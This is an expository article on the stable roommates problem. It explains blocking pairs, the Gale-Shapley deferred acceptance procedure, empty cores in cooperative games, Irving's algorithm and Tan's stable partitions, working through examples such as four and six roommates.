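# When no pairing is stable: the roommates problem and empty cores in cooperative games

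## Marriage markets, blocking pairs and the core

In the stable roommates problem, each person in a group ranks all the others, and the aim is to divide the group into pairs so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. For some groups, no such division exists. The problem belongs to matching theory, which deals with markets where people can't just buy what they want because the other party also has to agree, such as those matching students with colleges, doctors with hospitals, or kidney patients with donors. In cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of people can gain by acting together, the same failure is called an empty core, meaning that for any proposed outcome, some group can do better on its own.

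Matching theory starts from a short article by the American mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). They asked how colleges should choose among applicants who may prefer to go elsewhere. They simplified the problem to colleges with one place each, recast it in terms of marriage, and admitted in closing that they had by then "abandoned reality altogether". But Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, recounts that the clearing house through which most American doctors find their first jobs had already adopted similar ideas in the early 1950s.

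### Lists, matchings and blocking pairs

A *marriage market* has two sides, by custom men and women, and every pair has one member from each. A *roommates market* has a single group, in which any two people may pair. In both, each person ranks the possible partners from best to worst in a preference list. Each person also ranks staying single, and anyone below that option on the list is unacceptable to that person. A list without ties is called strict.

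A *matching* divides people into pairs, possibly leaving some single. A *blocking pair* is two people who are not matched to each other but who both prefer each other to their current partner, or to being single if they have none. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be alone than with their partner. A blocking pair matters because its members can pair up without anyone else's permission, even if any partners they leave end up worse off.

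This example market has three men and three women, all of whom prefer any partner to none. Their preference lists come from *Stable Matchings* (St. Jules, 2013), with names replacing the symbols.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Xenia | Zoe | Yara |
| Bruno | Zoe | Xenia | Yara |
| Carl | Zoe | Xenia | Yara |
| Xenia | Bruno | Carl | Adam |
| Yara | Carl | Adam | Bruno |
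| Zoe | Adam | Bruno | Carl |

Suppose Adam pairs with Yara, Bruno with Zoe and Carl with Xenia. Adam likes Zoe better than Yara, and Zoe likes Adam better than Bruno, so Adam and Zoe form a blocking pair. That Bruno would lose his first choice makes no difference. There are six ways to pair everyone off, and five of them fail like this:

| Matching | A blocking pair |
|---|---|
| Adam–Xenia, Bruno–Yara, Carl–Zoe | Bruno and Zoe |
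| Adam–Xenia, Bruno–Zoe, Carl–Yara | Carl and Xenia |
| Adam–Yara, Bruno–Xenia, Carl–Zoe | Adam and Zoe |
| Adam–Yara, Bruno–Zoe, Carl–Xenia | Adam and Zoe |
| Adam–Zoe, Bruno–Yara, Carl–Xenia | Bruno and Xenia |
| Adam–Zoe, Bruno–Xenia, Carl–Yara | none |

A matching that leaves people single is also unstable, because at least one man and one woman are then single and would rather be with each other. So this market has exactly one stable matching. Carl gets his last choice in it and would rather be with Zoe or Xenia, but both prefer the men they have.

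### Deferred acceptance

Checking every matching soon becomes impractical, because even ten men and ten women can be paired off in more than three million ways. Gale and Shapley found a procedure that produces a stable matching without this search. Each man first proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman provisionally holds the man she likes best among those who proposed to her and refuses the rest. In the next round, every man who is not held proposes to the next woman on his list, and each woman again keeps the best man she has, old or new. When no man has a further proposal to make, the women accept the men they hold. Economists call this *deferred acceptance*, because no woman commits before the end.

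On the six people above it runs as follows.

| Round | Proposals | Response | Xenia, Yara and Zoe now hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam to Xenia; Bruno and Carl to Zoe | Zoe keeps Bruno and refuses Carl | Adam, nobody, Bruno |
| 2 | Carl to Xenia | Xenia prefers Carl and drops Adam | Carl, nobody, Bruno |
| 3 | Adam to Zoe | Zoe prefers Adam and drops Bruno | Carl, nobody, Adam |
| 4 | Bruno to Xenia | Xenia prefers Bruno and drops Carl | Bruno, nobody, Adam |
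| 5 | Carl to Yara | Yara holds Carl | Bruno, Carl, Adam |

The result is the only stable matching. St. Jules's run of this example has a mistake in the third round, where Zoe refuses Adam although he is her first choice. That run ends with the pairs Adam–Yara, Bruno–Zoe and Carl–Xenia, which Adam and Zoe block. A single refusal in favour of a man she likes less can make the outcome unstable, and the proof that the procedure works shows why.

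The proof relies on men only moving down their preference lists and women only moving up theirs. A man proposes to a new woman only after one he prefers has refused him, and a woman lets a man go only for one she likes more.

The procedure must stop, because no man asks the same woman twice and there are finitely many women to ask. With *n* people on each side, Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds. For three men and three women the limit is five, which the example above reaches. The result is a matching, because each woman holds at most one man and at most one woman holds each man. If the sides are equal in number and everyone accepts everyone on the other side, nobody stays single. Once a woman has had a proposal, she always holds somebody. If all *n* women had refused a man, they would be holding *n* different men out of the other *n* − 1, which is impossible.

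Suppose John prefers Mary to his final partner. He worked down his list, so he proposed to Mary before his partner, and Mary refused him, immediately or later, for a man she preferred. She only ever replaces a man with one she likes better, so she also prefers her final partner to John, and John and Mary are not a blocking pair. The same reasoning applies to every man and every woman he prefers to his partner. No one would rather be alone, because men propose only to women they find acceptable and women refuse men they find unacceptable. This proves the marriage theorem, that every marriage market has a stable matching. The theorem also holds when preferences include ties, because people can break them arbitrarily before they start.

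Many markets have several stable matchings, and which one the procedure produces can depend on who proposes. In another of Gale and Shapley's examples, each of three men puts a different woman first, and each woman ranks last the man who puts her first. If the men propose, the procedure ends in one round, and every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. If the women propose, the reverse happens. Both matchings are stable, and so is a third in which everybody gets their second choice. Gale and Shapley proved that everyone on the proposing side gets the best partner they have in any stable matching.

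Their argument starts from the first time a woman refuses a man she could have in some stable matching. Suppose this happens when Mary refuses John for Paul. No woman whom Paul could have in a stable matching has refused him yet, so he prefers Mary to any other partner he could have in one. In the stable matching that pairs Mary with John, Paul and Mary would therefore rather be with each other. They would block it, which contradicts its stability, so no such refusal ever happens. By a similar argument, the women get the worst partners they have in any stable matching. When Adam, Bruno and Carl proposed, the women still got their first choices, which can happen only if the market has a single stable matching.

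### Coalitions and the core

In non-cooperative game theory, theorists specify each individual's possible moves, their order, and what each player knows. In cooperative game theory, as Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games*, the actors are groups and the theorist leaves the moves out. The theorist specifies only the players and what the members of each *coalition*, meaning any set of players who can act together, can secure for themselves without help from the rest. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. The economist Francis Edgeworth described such outcomes in 1881 as "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in the 1950s.

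Shapley and Roth shared the 2012 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, and the background paper to it, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), has a good example with numbers. Mary, a senior partner in a firm, and two juniors, Peter and Paul, together earn 135. On her own Mary could earn 50, and each junior 10. Mary with one junior could earn 90, and the two juniors without her 25. Write *v*(*S*) for what a coalition *S* can earn and *x*ᵢ for the pay of player *i*. A division of the 135 is in the core if every coalition already receives at least what it could earn by leaving:

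$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

Mary must therefore get at least 50. The juniors must get at least 25 between them, so she can get at most 110. She can get any amount in that range if the rest is divided suitably between the juniors. For example, if she gets 50 and Peter and Paul get 42.5 each, no single person or pair can do better without the others.

The core appeals to economists because an outcome outside it should not last. If people have all the time they need to strike deals, a coalition that can do better will eventually form. That is a strong assumption, since real markets have deadlines and poor information. The definition also does not guarantee that a core outcome exists.

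The partnership is a *game with transferable utility*, or TU game, in which a coalition earns a total that its members may divide as they like. Matching markets of Gale and Shapley's kind are *games without transferable utility*, or NTU games, in which a coalition has a set of possible payoff lists and its members cannot freely compensate one another. Two friends who run a market stall can split the takings in any proportion, so if one gets a better offer, the other can give up part of their share to keep the stall going. But if two friends share a tent and one's snoring keeps the other awake, the snorer cannot transfer any sleep to the other.

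A roommate who snores could compensate the other with money. In *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, Kaneko and Wooders separate two conditions that a transferable-utility (TU) game needs. The rules must allow payments between players, and an extra unit of money must be worth the same to a player whatever else happens. They illustrate the first condition with three voters who choose between two proposals by majority. One proposal is worth 10 each to the first two voters and nothing to the third; the other is worth 15 to the third and nothing to the others. Without payments, the only possible results are 10, 10 and 0 or 0, 0 and 15. With payments, the first two voters can each give 5 to the third, which results in 5, 5 and 10, or the three can divide the 20 in any other way.

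Many matching markets rule out payments. The Academy mentions American hospitals, which fix wages before the market for new doctors opens, and organ donation, where most people find payment repugnant. *The core of a cooperative game without side payments* (Aumann, 1961) studies the core of such games. The definition barely changes. A coalition can improve on an outcome if it can use its own resources to bring about another that all its members prefer.

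### Why the core and the stable matchings coincide

To treat a marriage market as a game, we must specify what each coalition can achieve on its own. Roth and Sotomayor (1990), in *The structure of the set of stable matchings*, base this on the rule that a marriage needs only the consent of the man and the woman. A coalition can therefore bring about any arrangement in which its members pair up with each other or stay single. In Manea's *Matching Theory* (2016), a coalition *S* blocks a matching μ if there is another matching ν in which each member of *S* is single or paired with another member, and every member prefers ν to μ. The core is the set of matchings that no coalition blocks.

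This core is exactly the set of stable matchings. Every matching in the core is stable because a single person counts as a coalition, as does a man with a woman. A matching that no coalition blocks therefore has no blocking pair and nobody who would rather be alone.

For the other direction, suppose some coalition *S* blocks μ by means of ν, and let *i* be any member of *S*. If *i* is single in ν, then *i* prefers being single to their outcome in μ. Otherwise *i* has a partner *j* in ν, who also belongs to *S*, and *i* and *j* prefer each other to their outcomes in μ, so they are a blocking pair. In either case μ is not stable. For example, if two men and two women can all do better by leaving μ and forming two couples, either couple would do just as well by leaving on its own.

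Mary, Peter and Paul can together produce something that no two of them can. In a marriage market, by contrast, a group of twenty can do only what its couples and single members could do separately. Biró and Fleiner prove in *Fractional Solutions for NTU-Games* that, in general, it is enough to check for blocking by coalitions that can achieve something their own parts cannot.

So far, a coalition has counted as blocking only if every member gains. A stricter test also counts a coalition as blocking if some members gain and none loses. Cho (2016), in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*, records that with strict lists both tests select the same matchings. Suppose a member *i* of such a coalition gains. If *i* gains by becoming single, the matching was not stable. Otherwise *i* has a new partner *j*, who does not lose. Since *j* has also changed partners and a strict list has no ties, *j* must gain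 too, so *i* and *j* are a blocking pair under the original test. With ties, the two tests can give different results. If one man is indifferent between two women who both want him, either match is stable. Under the stricter test, however, the woman left out can always form a coalition with him in which she gains and he loses nothing. The ordinary core then has two matchings and the stricter one has none.

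In a marriage market, the core equals the set of stable matchings partly because everyone has at most one partner. Roth and Sotomayor point out that in some more complex markets the stable matchings are only part of the core, and that when people on both sides can have several partners, a matching without blocking pairs may not be in the core.

The marriage result still holds when couples can divide money between them. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik studied the assignment game, a marriage market in which each couple produces a sum that it can split freely. *General Matching Games* (2025) restates the finding that the stable outcomes are again exactly the core. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that this core is never empty and that its outcomes always use a matching with the largest possible total. When the two sides are employers and workers, core wages can lie anywhere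 between a lowest level, which is best for every employer, and a highest level, which is best for every worker. The lowest wages can be reached by an adapted form of deferred acceptance in which an employer whom a worker refuses either raises the offer or turns to another worker.

In a marriage market without money, the core is the set of stable matchings, and a stable matching always exists, so the core is never empty, whatever the preference lists. The proof that the core consists of the stable matchings uses only the fact that people pair off, so it also holds in a roommates market. The proof that a stable matching exists needs two sides, because each person must be either a proposer or a receiver throughout. If everyone in a single group both proposes and receives, Adam may hold an offer from Bruno while Carl holds Adam's, and the procedure can stop without forming any couples. Sometimes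 no procedure can succeed, as Gale and Shapley showed in the same article with an example of four roommates who have no stable matching and whose core is therefore empty.

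## Gale and Shapley's four roommates

Gale and Shapley stated the problem for an even number of boys, and their example has four. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the “Stable Roommates” Problem*, numbers the boys 1 to 4 and lists their preferences like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
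| 4 | anyone | anyone | anyone |

Person 1 most wants to room with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. All three rank 4 last. The four can pair off in three ways, depending on who rooms with 4.

| Matching | Blocking pair | Why they would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 2 and 3 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to 4 |
| 1–3, 2–4 | 1 and 2 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to 4 |
| 1–4, 2–3 | 1 and 3 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to 4 |

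How person 4 ranks the others doesn't matter. Gale and Shapley write that "whoever has to room with δ will want to move out", where δ is person 4. One of the other two will take that roommate in, because he is that person's favourite. Leaving people single doesn't help. Abeledo and Isaak point out in *A Characterization of Graphs which Assure the Existence of Stable Matchings* that if one of the four is single, so is another, and those two would rather be together.

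Suppose the boys start in pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and any two who prefer each other to their current roommates move in together. Boy 2 leaves 1 for 3, so 1 has to room with 4. Then 3 leaves 2 for 1, so 2 rooms with 4. Then 1 leaves 3 for 2, so 3 is back with 4. Each move gives both boys in the new pair a roommate they prefer, yet after three moves the original pairs return.

Person 4 is in the example only to make the number of boys even. Glitzner and Manlove (2025), in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, note that three people are enough. Without 4, one of the three has to be alone, and he and the person who likes him best form a blocking pair. Pittel and Irving (1994), in *Upper Bound for the Solvability Probability of a Random Stable Roommates Instance*, remark that examples with no stable matching exist at every size from four up. Adding two people who are each other's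 favourites, for example, turns the four-person example into a six-person one. Any stable matching must pair those two, and the original four still have no stable matching among themselves.

### Everyone proposes and everyone receives

Deferred acceptance adapts easily to a single group. In Irving's version, people propose one at a time, and the rules for holding and refusing proposals stay the same. Tan (1991), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of a Complete Stable Matching*, observes that the difference from the marriage market is that each person both makes and receives proposals. Someone holding a proposal can still make his own.

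| Step | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 holds it |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 holds it |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 holds it |
| 4 | 4 to each of the others, in the order of his list | all three already hold something better and refuse |

Nobody has any proposals left to make, and no pairs have formed. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each hold a proposal from their second choice, while their favourite holds theirs. Person 2, for example, holds 1's proposal, and 3 holds 2's.

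In the marriage proof, if John prefers Mary to his final partner, she must have refused him for someone she liked better. This argument fails for the roommates. If we pair 1 with 2 because 2 holds 1's proposal, then 2 prefers 3 to his partner, just as John prefers Mary to his. The marriage argument would imply that 3 had refused 2, but 3 still holds 2's proposal.

The argument fails at that line. In a marriage market, a man ends up with the woman who holds his proposal, so every woman he likes better has rejected him. Person 2 ends up with someone whose proposal he holds, so we can't conclude that the people he likes better have rejected him. Pairing 2 with 3 instead gives 3 the same problem, because 1 holds 3's proposal.

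In a marriage market, men propose down their lists while women move up theirs by keeping the best proposal they receive, and a couple forms when a woman keeps a man's proposal. In a roommates market, each person does both, and he has a partner only if the person keeping his proposal is also the one whose proposal he keeps. Person 2 kept person 1's proposal, but person 1 kept person 3's, so the procedure left him without a partner.

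Part of the marriage argument still applies to roommates. Irving proved that if one person refuses another during the proposal procedure, no stable matching pairs them. The proof resembles the proof that proposing men get their best stable partners, and it does not require people to be divided into two sides. So in any stable matching, nobody gets a partner he prefers to the person holding his proposal, or one he likes less than the person whose proposal he holds.

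In the example, this rules out every partner for 4. Persons 1, 2 and 3 would therefore have to pair off among themselves, which three people can't do. So the procedure shows that this example has no stable matching.

The two sides can also be restored artificially. In *Marriage and Roommate*, Iwama and Miyazaki (2023) develop a suggestion by Dean and Munshi to replace each person with two copies, a man and a woman, who both have the original person's list. Man 1 ranks women 2, 3 and 4, woman 1 ranks men 2, 3 and 4, and so on. This is a marriage market, so it has a stable matching. That matching corresponds to a stable matching of the roommates if it is symmetric, meaning that whenever man 1 marries woman 2, man 2 marries woman 1.

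For the four boys, the copied market has exactly two stable matchings. If the men propose, man 1 marries woman 2, man 2 marries woman 3, and man 3 marries woman 1, while both copies of person 4 stay single. If the women propose, the result is the mirror image. Neither matching is symmetric. In both, one copy of person 1 is paired with person 2 and the other with person 3, so the copies cannot be merged back into one boy with one roommate.

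### Circles of four and circles of three

A cycle of first choices does not by itself rule out a stable matching. Suppose four people sit in a circle, and each ranks the next person first, the previous one second and the one opposite last. Person 1 proposes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. All four proposals are held, so the procedure stops without forming couples here too. But the matching 1–2 and 3–4 is stable. Persons 1 and 3 have their first choices, so neither would leave, and 2 and 4 have their second choices and rank each other last, so they would not pair up. The matching 2–3 and 4–1 is stable for the same reason, with the roles exchanged.

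We can treat the circle of four as a marriage market in which 1 and 3 are the men, 2 and 4 are the women, and only the men's proposals are accepted. This doesn't work for a circle of three. If 1 proposes and 2 receives, then 3 sits between a proposer and a receiver, so whichever role he takes, one of his neighbours has the same role.

A *preference cycle* is a circle of three or more people, each of whom prefers the next person to the previous one, and the previous one to being alone. Klaus (2013), in *Consistency and its Converse for Roommate Markets*, calls any such circle a ring, but here *ring* means a preference cycle in which no member can get an outsider he prefers to the person before him. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form a ring because the only outsider is 4, whom all three rank last. A ring with an even number of members can always be split into stable pairs in two ways, a result of Tan's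 that Pittel and Irving restate. An odd ring rules out a stable matching, and Tan proved that a stable matching exists whenever there is no odd ring.

A marriage market has no odd preference cycles, and therefore no odd rings. Each member of a cycle must find both neighbours acceptable, so men and women alternate around it and their total number is even.

Abeledo and Isaak proved a converse. If we know which pairs of people accept each other but not how they rank one another, a stable matching is certain to exist only if the people can be divided into two groups so that every acceptable pair has one member in each. Otherwise, some odd number of people form a circle in which neighbours accept each other. Suppose each of them ranks the next person first and the previous one second. Because their number is odd, any matching leaves at least one member without a partner in the circle. He would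 rather be with the person before him, who ranks him first, so the two are a blocking pair. The four roommates are the case where the circle has three members.

### A preference cycle is not enough

We can change the example so that 1 and 4 are each other's favourites. Person 1's list becomes 4, 2, 3, and the other boys' lists stay as they were. Persons 1, 2 and 3 still form a preference cycle, because 1 still prefers 2 to 3. But the matching 1–4, 2–3 is now stable, because 1, 2 and 4 all have their first choices and 3, who would prefer 1, can't persuade him to switch.

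Two people who are each other's favourites must be together in every stable matching, because otherwise they would block it. *The Roommate Game*, by Dennett and Bolognese, describes a class of mathematics teachers who worked through such a case, with four women moving into a dormitory. Allison and Chloe put each other first, so if they were separated they would ask to change rooms. Pairing them gives a stable matching, whatever the other two think of each other.

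If 1 ranked 4 second instead of last, the pairing 1–4, 2–3 would be stable, even if 4 ranked 1 last. Person 1 would rather have 2, but 2 has his favourite, 3. Person 3 would rather have 1, but 1 now prefers 4. Person 4 might rather have 2 or 3, but they prefer each other to him. By symmetry, moving 4 up to second on 2's or 3's list would also produce a stable pairing.

An odd preference cycle therefore means only that a market may have no stable matching. Chung (2000), in *On the Existence of Stable Roommate Matchings*, showed that a market with no odd preference cycle always has one. Klaus uses this result to place marriage markets within the class of markets with no odd preference cycles, and that class within the solvable markets, which have at least one stable matching. The changed example is solvable even though it has an odd cycle. If everyone ranks the others by tidiness, preferences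 can't form a cycle, yet the market isn't a marriage market. Its stable matching pairs the tidiest two, then the next two, and so on.

### One market in twenty-seven

When four people all accept one another and have no ties in their rankings, every unsolvable market can be found by hand. If two people are each other's favourites, the matching that pairs them is stable. If no two are, a trail that goes from any person to their favourite, then to that person's favourite, and so on, must return to someone already on it, which closes a circle of three or four people.

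Suppose the first choices form a circle of four, with 1 wanting 2, 2 wanting 3, 3 wanting 4 and 4 wanting 1. The matching 1–2, 3–4 gives 1 and 3 their favourites, so only 2 and 4 could block it. Likewise, only 1 and 3 could block 2–3, 4–1. If both pairs block, then everyone ranks the person opposite second. The matching 1–3, 2–4 is then stable, because each person would leave only for his favourite, who ranks him last.

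Suppose instead that 1, 2 and 3 form the circle, and that one of them, say 1, ranks 4 second. The matching 1–4, 2–3 is then unstable only if 3 prefers 4 to 2 and 4 prefers 3 to 1. In that case, by the same reasoning, the matching 3–4, 1–2 is unstable only if 2 prefers 4 to 1 and 4 prefers 2 to 3. If that is also true, the matching 2–4, 1–3 is unstable only if 4 prefers 1 to 2. But 4 can't prefer 3 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, so one of the three matchings is stable.

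The only unsolvable four-person markets, then, are those like Gale and Shapley's, with one outcast whom the other three all rank last and a preference cycle among those three. If everybody's list is random, with all orders equally likely, their share is easy to work out. There are four choices of outcast. Each of the others ranks him last with probability 1/3, so all three do with probability 1/27. Each of those three then puts one of the other two first, which gives eight patterns, and two of the eight are circles, one in each direction. The probability that a market is unsolvable is

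$$4 \times \frac{1}{27} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{27}.$$

Of the 1,296 possible sets of lists, 48 have no stable matching. This agrees with Boris Pittel's 1993 calculation that 26/27 of the sets, about 96 percent, have a stable matching. Mertens (2015), in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem*, obtains the same figure from a general formula. For four people, the formula adds the probabilities of eight possible rings of three, since there are four possible outcasts and two directions for each ring. Each ring has probability 1/216 because each of its three members must have one particular list out of six.

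The low figure holds only for small groups. Chin and Michelen (2026) proved in *The Random Stable Roommates Problem Typically Has No Solution* that the chance of a stable matching tends to zero as the even number of people grows.

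## Six roommates: how odd rings decide whether a stable matching exists

A market can be unsolvable even when no one is everybody's last choice, as person 4 is in Gale and Shapley's example. Suppose six people form two trios. Person 1 likes 2 best, 2 likes 3 best, and 3 likes 1 best. Persons 4, 5 and 6 have the same circular preferences, and everyone ranks the other trio below their own.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
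|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Six people can pair off in only 15 ways, so we could check them all, but twenty people can pair off in 654,729,075 ways. Irving's algorithm avoids this search by deleting names from the preference lists until either every list has one name left, which gives a stable matching, or some list is empty, which means there is none.

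### Irving's two phases

The first phase is the proposal procedure, with an added rule for shortening the lists. Whenever someone holds a proposal, he deletes everyone he ranks below the proposer, and they delete him. These deletions never rule out a stable matching, because nobody in a stable matching has a partner he likes less than the person whose proposal he holds.

In the two trios, each person proposes to his favourite, and nobody refuses. Person 1 holds 3's proposal and ranks 4, 5 and 6 below 3, so he deletes all three. The others do the same, which leaves everyone with two names:

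| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names left | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 5 |

With the four roommates, this phase was enough, because everyone refused person 4 and his list emptied. Here it settles nothing.

In the second phase, Irving looks for what he called an *all-or-nothing cycle*, a sequence of people in which the second name on each person's list is the first name on the next person's list, with the last person leading back to the first. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form such a cycle. Person 3 is second on 1's list and first on 2's, person 1 is second on 2's list and first on 3's, and person 2 is second on 3's list and first on 1's.

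The first person on each member's list now refuses him, so he must propose to the second. After each refusal, the two people delete each other from their lists.

| Step | 1's list | 2's list | 3's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the second phase | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 refuses 1 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 refuses 2 | 3 | empty | 1 |
| 1 refuses 3 | empty | empty | empty |

The lists of 4, 5 and 6 would empty in the same way, but one empty list is enough to show that the two trios have no stable matching. Irving proved that if a market has any stable matching, at least one survives every round of deletions.

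The cycle gets its name because, in any stable matching that uses only the remaining names, either every member gets his first remaining choice or none does. Suppose 1 is paired with his first choice, 2. Person 2 prefers 3 to 1, so 3 must be with someone he likes better than 2, or else 2 and 3 would pair up. The only such person left on 3's list is 1. Each member who gets his first choice forces the previous member to get his too. In a trio this is impossible, because 1 can't be with both 2 and 3. So none of the three gets his first choice, and deleting those names leaves them with nobody.

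The circle of four people, which has two stable matchings, shows the other possibility. The first phase leaves each person with two choices, the next person and then the previous one. Persons 1 and 3 form an all-or-nothing cycle, and both can have their first choices, 2 and 4, because these are different people outside the cycle. That gives the stable matching 1–2, 3–4. Irving showed that in such a case, moving each member of the cycle to his second remaining choice produces another stable matching. The members do worse, but each person they leave gets someone he prefers and so doesn't want his old partner back. The deletions therefore remove one stable matching but leave the other, 2–3, 4–1.

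So a list empties in the second phase when the people refusing and the people being refused are the same group. Tan (1990), in *A Maximum Stable Matching for the Roommates Problem*, proved that this happens only in cycles with an odd number of members, each of whom has exactly two names left. He found that, for some fixed *m*, the first name on each member's list is the member *m* places further along the cycle, and the second is the member *m* + 1 places along. In the trio, *m* is 1. The lists are also symmetric at this stage, so if Bruno is first on Adam's list, Adam is last on Bruno's. Going *m* places along the cycle and then another *m* + 1 therefore leads back to the start. This means the length of the cycle must divide 2*m* + 1, which is odd, so the length is odd.

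### How much work it takes

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had asked for an efficient way to find a stable matching among roommates. He suggested that the problem might be NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Chin and Michelen describe this as a conjecture that Irving refuted. With *n* people, the lists contain fewer than *n*² names, and every step of Irving's algorithm deletes some, so its running time grows only in proportion to *n*². His program took less than five seconds on average for 90 people on a PDP-11/44 minicomputer. He couldn't try larger groups because of limited memory.

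Reading all the lists already takes about *n*² steps. In their 1989 book on stable matching, Dan Gusfield and Irving listed as an open problem whether one could tell if a stable matching exists without reading them all. Rosenbaum (2026), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability*, proved that any method that decides this by asking yes/no questions about people's preferences needs a number of questions proportional to *n*² in the worst case. This holds even if the method chooses its questions at random, and even if a single question can cover up to a quarter of the group.

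Rosenbaum's proof starts from the known result that if Alice and Bob each have a string of zeros and ones, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the strings to find out whether both strings have a one in the same position. Rosenbaum turns the two strings into a roommates market that is unsolvable exactly when the strings share a one, because a shared one creates a copy of Gale and Shapley's example. If there were a quick method for the roommates problem, Alice and Bob could use it to compare their strings quickly, which is impossible.

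Learning everyone's complete list takes at most about *n*² log *n* yes/no questions. So finding out whether a group has a stable matching is nearly as much work as learning all its members' preferences, and a housing office can't replace a long questionnaire with a short one that always gives the right answer.

### Tan's stable partition

Irving's algorithm can show that a market is unsolvable, but only to people who understand why each deletion is safe. Tan wanted evidence that would convince someone who knew only the definition of the problem. He found it in the *stable partition*, an arrangement that places each person in a ring of three or more, in a pair, or alone. Everyone then has a next person and a previous person. In a pair, the partner is both. Someone alone counts as his own next and previous person, and ranks himself last. The arrangement must meet two conditions:

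1. Nobody prefers the previous person to the next one.
2. No two people both prefer each other to the person before them.

If everyone is in a pair, the first condition holds automatically and the second means there is no blocking pair. A stable matching of the whole group is therefore a stable partition made up of pairs.

For the two trios, the arrangement (1 2 3)(4 5 6) meets both conditions. Each person ranks the next one first and the previous one second, so the first condition holds. Person 1 prefers only 2 to the person before him, 3. But 1 is himself the person before 2, so 2 can't prefer him to that person. The same applies to everyone else, so the second condition holds too. Gale and Shapley's four roommates have the stable partition (1 2 3)(4). Person 4 would rather be with anybody than alone, but the others all prefer the person before them to him.

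The definition has to place everybody at once because whether a ring holds together depends on the people outside it. A member may prefer an outsider, and whether the outsider would accept him depends on who the outsider is already with. *Structural and Algorithmic Results for Stable Cycles and Partitions in the Roommates Problem* (Glitzner and Manlove, 2024) gives a market whose stable partition is the same two trios, but they are much harder to spot.

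| Person | Preference list | Person before him in (1 2 3)(4 5 6) | People he prefers to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 4, 3 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 1, 2, 6 | 2 | 5, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6, 2, 3 | 6 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | 6, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 4 | 6, 2 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Person 6 prefers everyone in the other trio to the members of his own, and 2, 3 and 4 each have a favourite in the other trio. To check the second condition, we look for two people who appear in each other's last column and find none. For example, 1 wants 5, but 5 wants only 6 and 2.

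Irving's algorithm finds the trios in this market. In the first phase, persons 1 and 2 refuse person 6, and person 3 then holds his proposal. The second phase finds an all-or-nothing cycle of 3 and 4 and, after the deletions, another of 2 and 6. Neither round of deletions empties a list. Person 1's list is now 2, 3, person 2's is 3, 1, and so on, the same lists that the two trios had after the first phase. The next deletions would empty the lists of a whole trio.

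Tan's algorithm differs from Irving's only at this point. When removing a cycle would empty a list, Tan leaves the cycle in place, sets its members aside as an odd ring and carries on with everyone else. The first name on each member's list is the next person in the ring, and the last name is the previous one. At the end, each person is in an odd ring, has one name left on their list, or has none, and these groups form a stable partition. Every market therefore has at least one stable partition, and finding one also takes time proportional to *n*².

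### Why an odd ring rules out a stable matching

Tan's main theorem is that a market has a stable matching exactly when its stable partitions contain no odd ring of three or more people. He also counted a person alone as an odd group, because he wanted everyone to have a partner. But when the number of people is odd, someone has to be alone even if they all accept one another, and the market can still have a stable matching.

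Once we know that a stable partition exists, it is easy to show that a market without odd rings is solvable. In an even ring of four or more people, we can pair every other person with the next one. Everyone then gets either the next person or the previous one, so nobody is worse off than with the previous person. By the second condition, no two people both prefer each other to the people before them in their rings, so there is no blocking pair.

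For the other direction, suppose the two trios had a stable matching. Call a person a winner if he prefers his partner to the person before him in the ring, and a loser if he doesn't. A winner's partner must be a loser, because two paired winners would break the second condition. So there are at least as many losers as winners.

But two neighbours in a ring can't both be losers. Suppose 1 and 2 were both losers. Then 1 would have 3 or someone he likes less, so he would prefer 2 to his partner. Person 2 would have 1 or someone he likes less, but he can't have 1, because then 1 would have his favourite and be a winner. So 2 would also prefer 1 to his partner, making 1 and 2 a blocking pair. Any two members of a trio are neighbours, so each trio has at most one loser. That makes at least four winners and at most two losers, which contradicts the earlier count.

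The same argument works for any even number of people who all accept one another. An odd ring always has more winners than losers, because if no two neighbours are losers, fewer than half of its members can be. Even rings have at least as many winners as losers. If two people who form a pair in the partition stay together, neither wins or loses, and if they separate, at least one wins. A person who is alone in the partition wins by getting any partner. So a single odd ring makes winners outnumber losers, which is impossible in a stable matching. Anyone who has a stable partition can check this without knowing Irving's algorithm.

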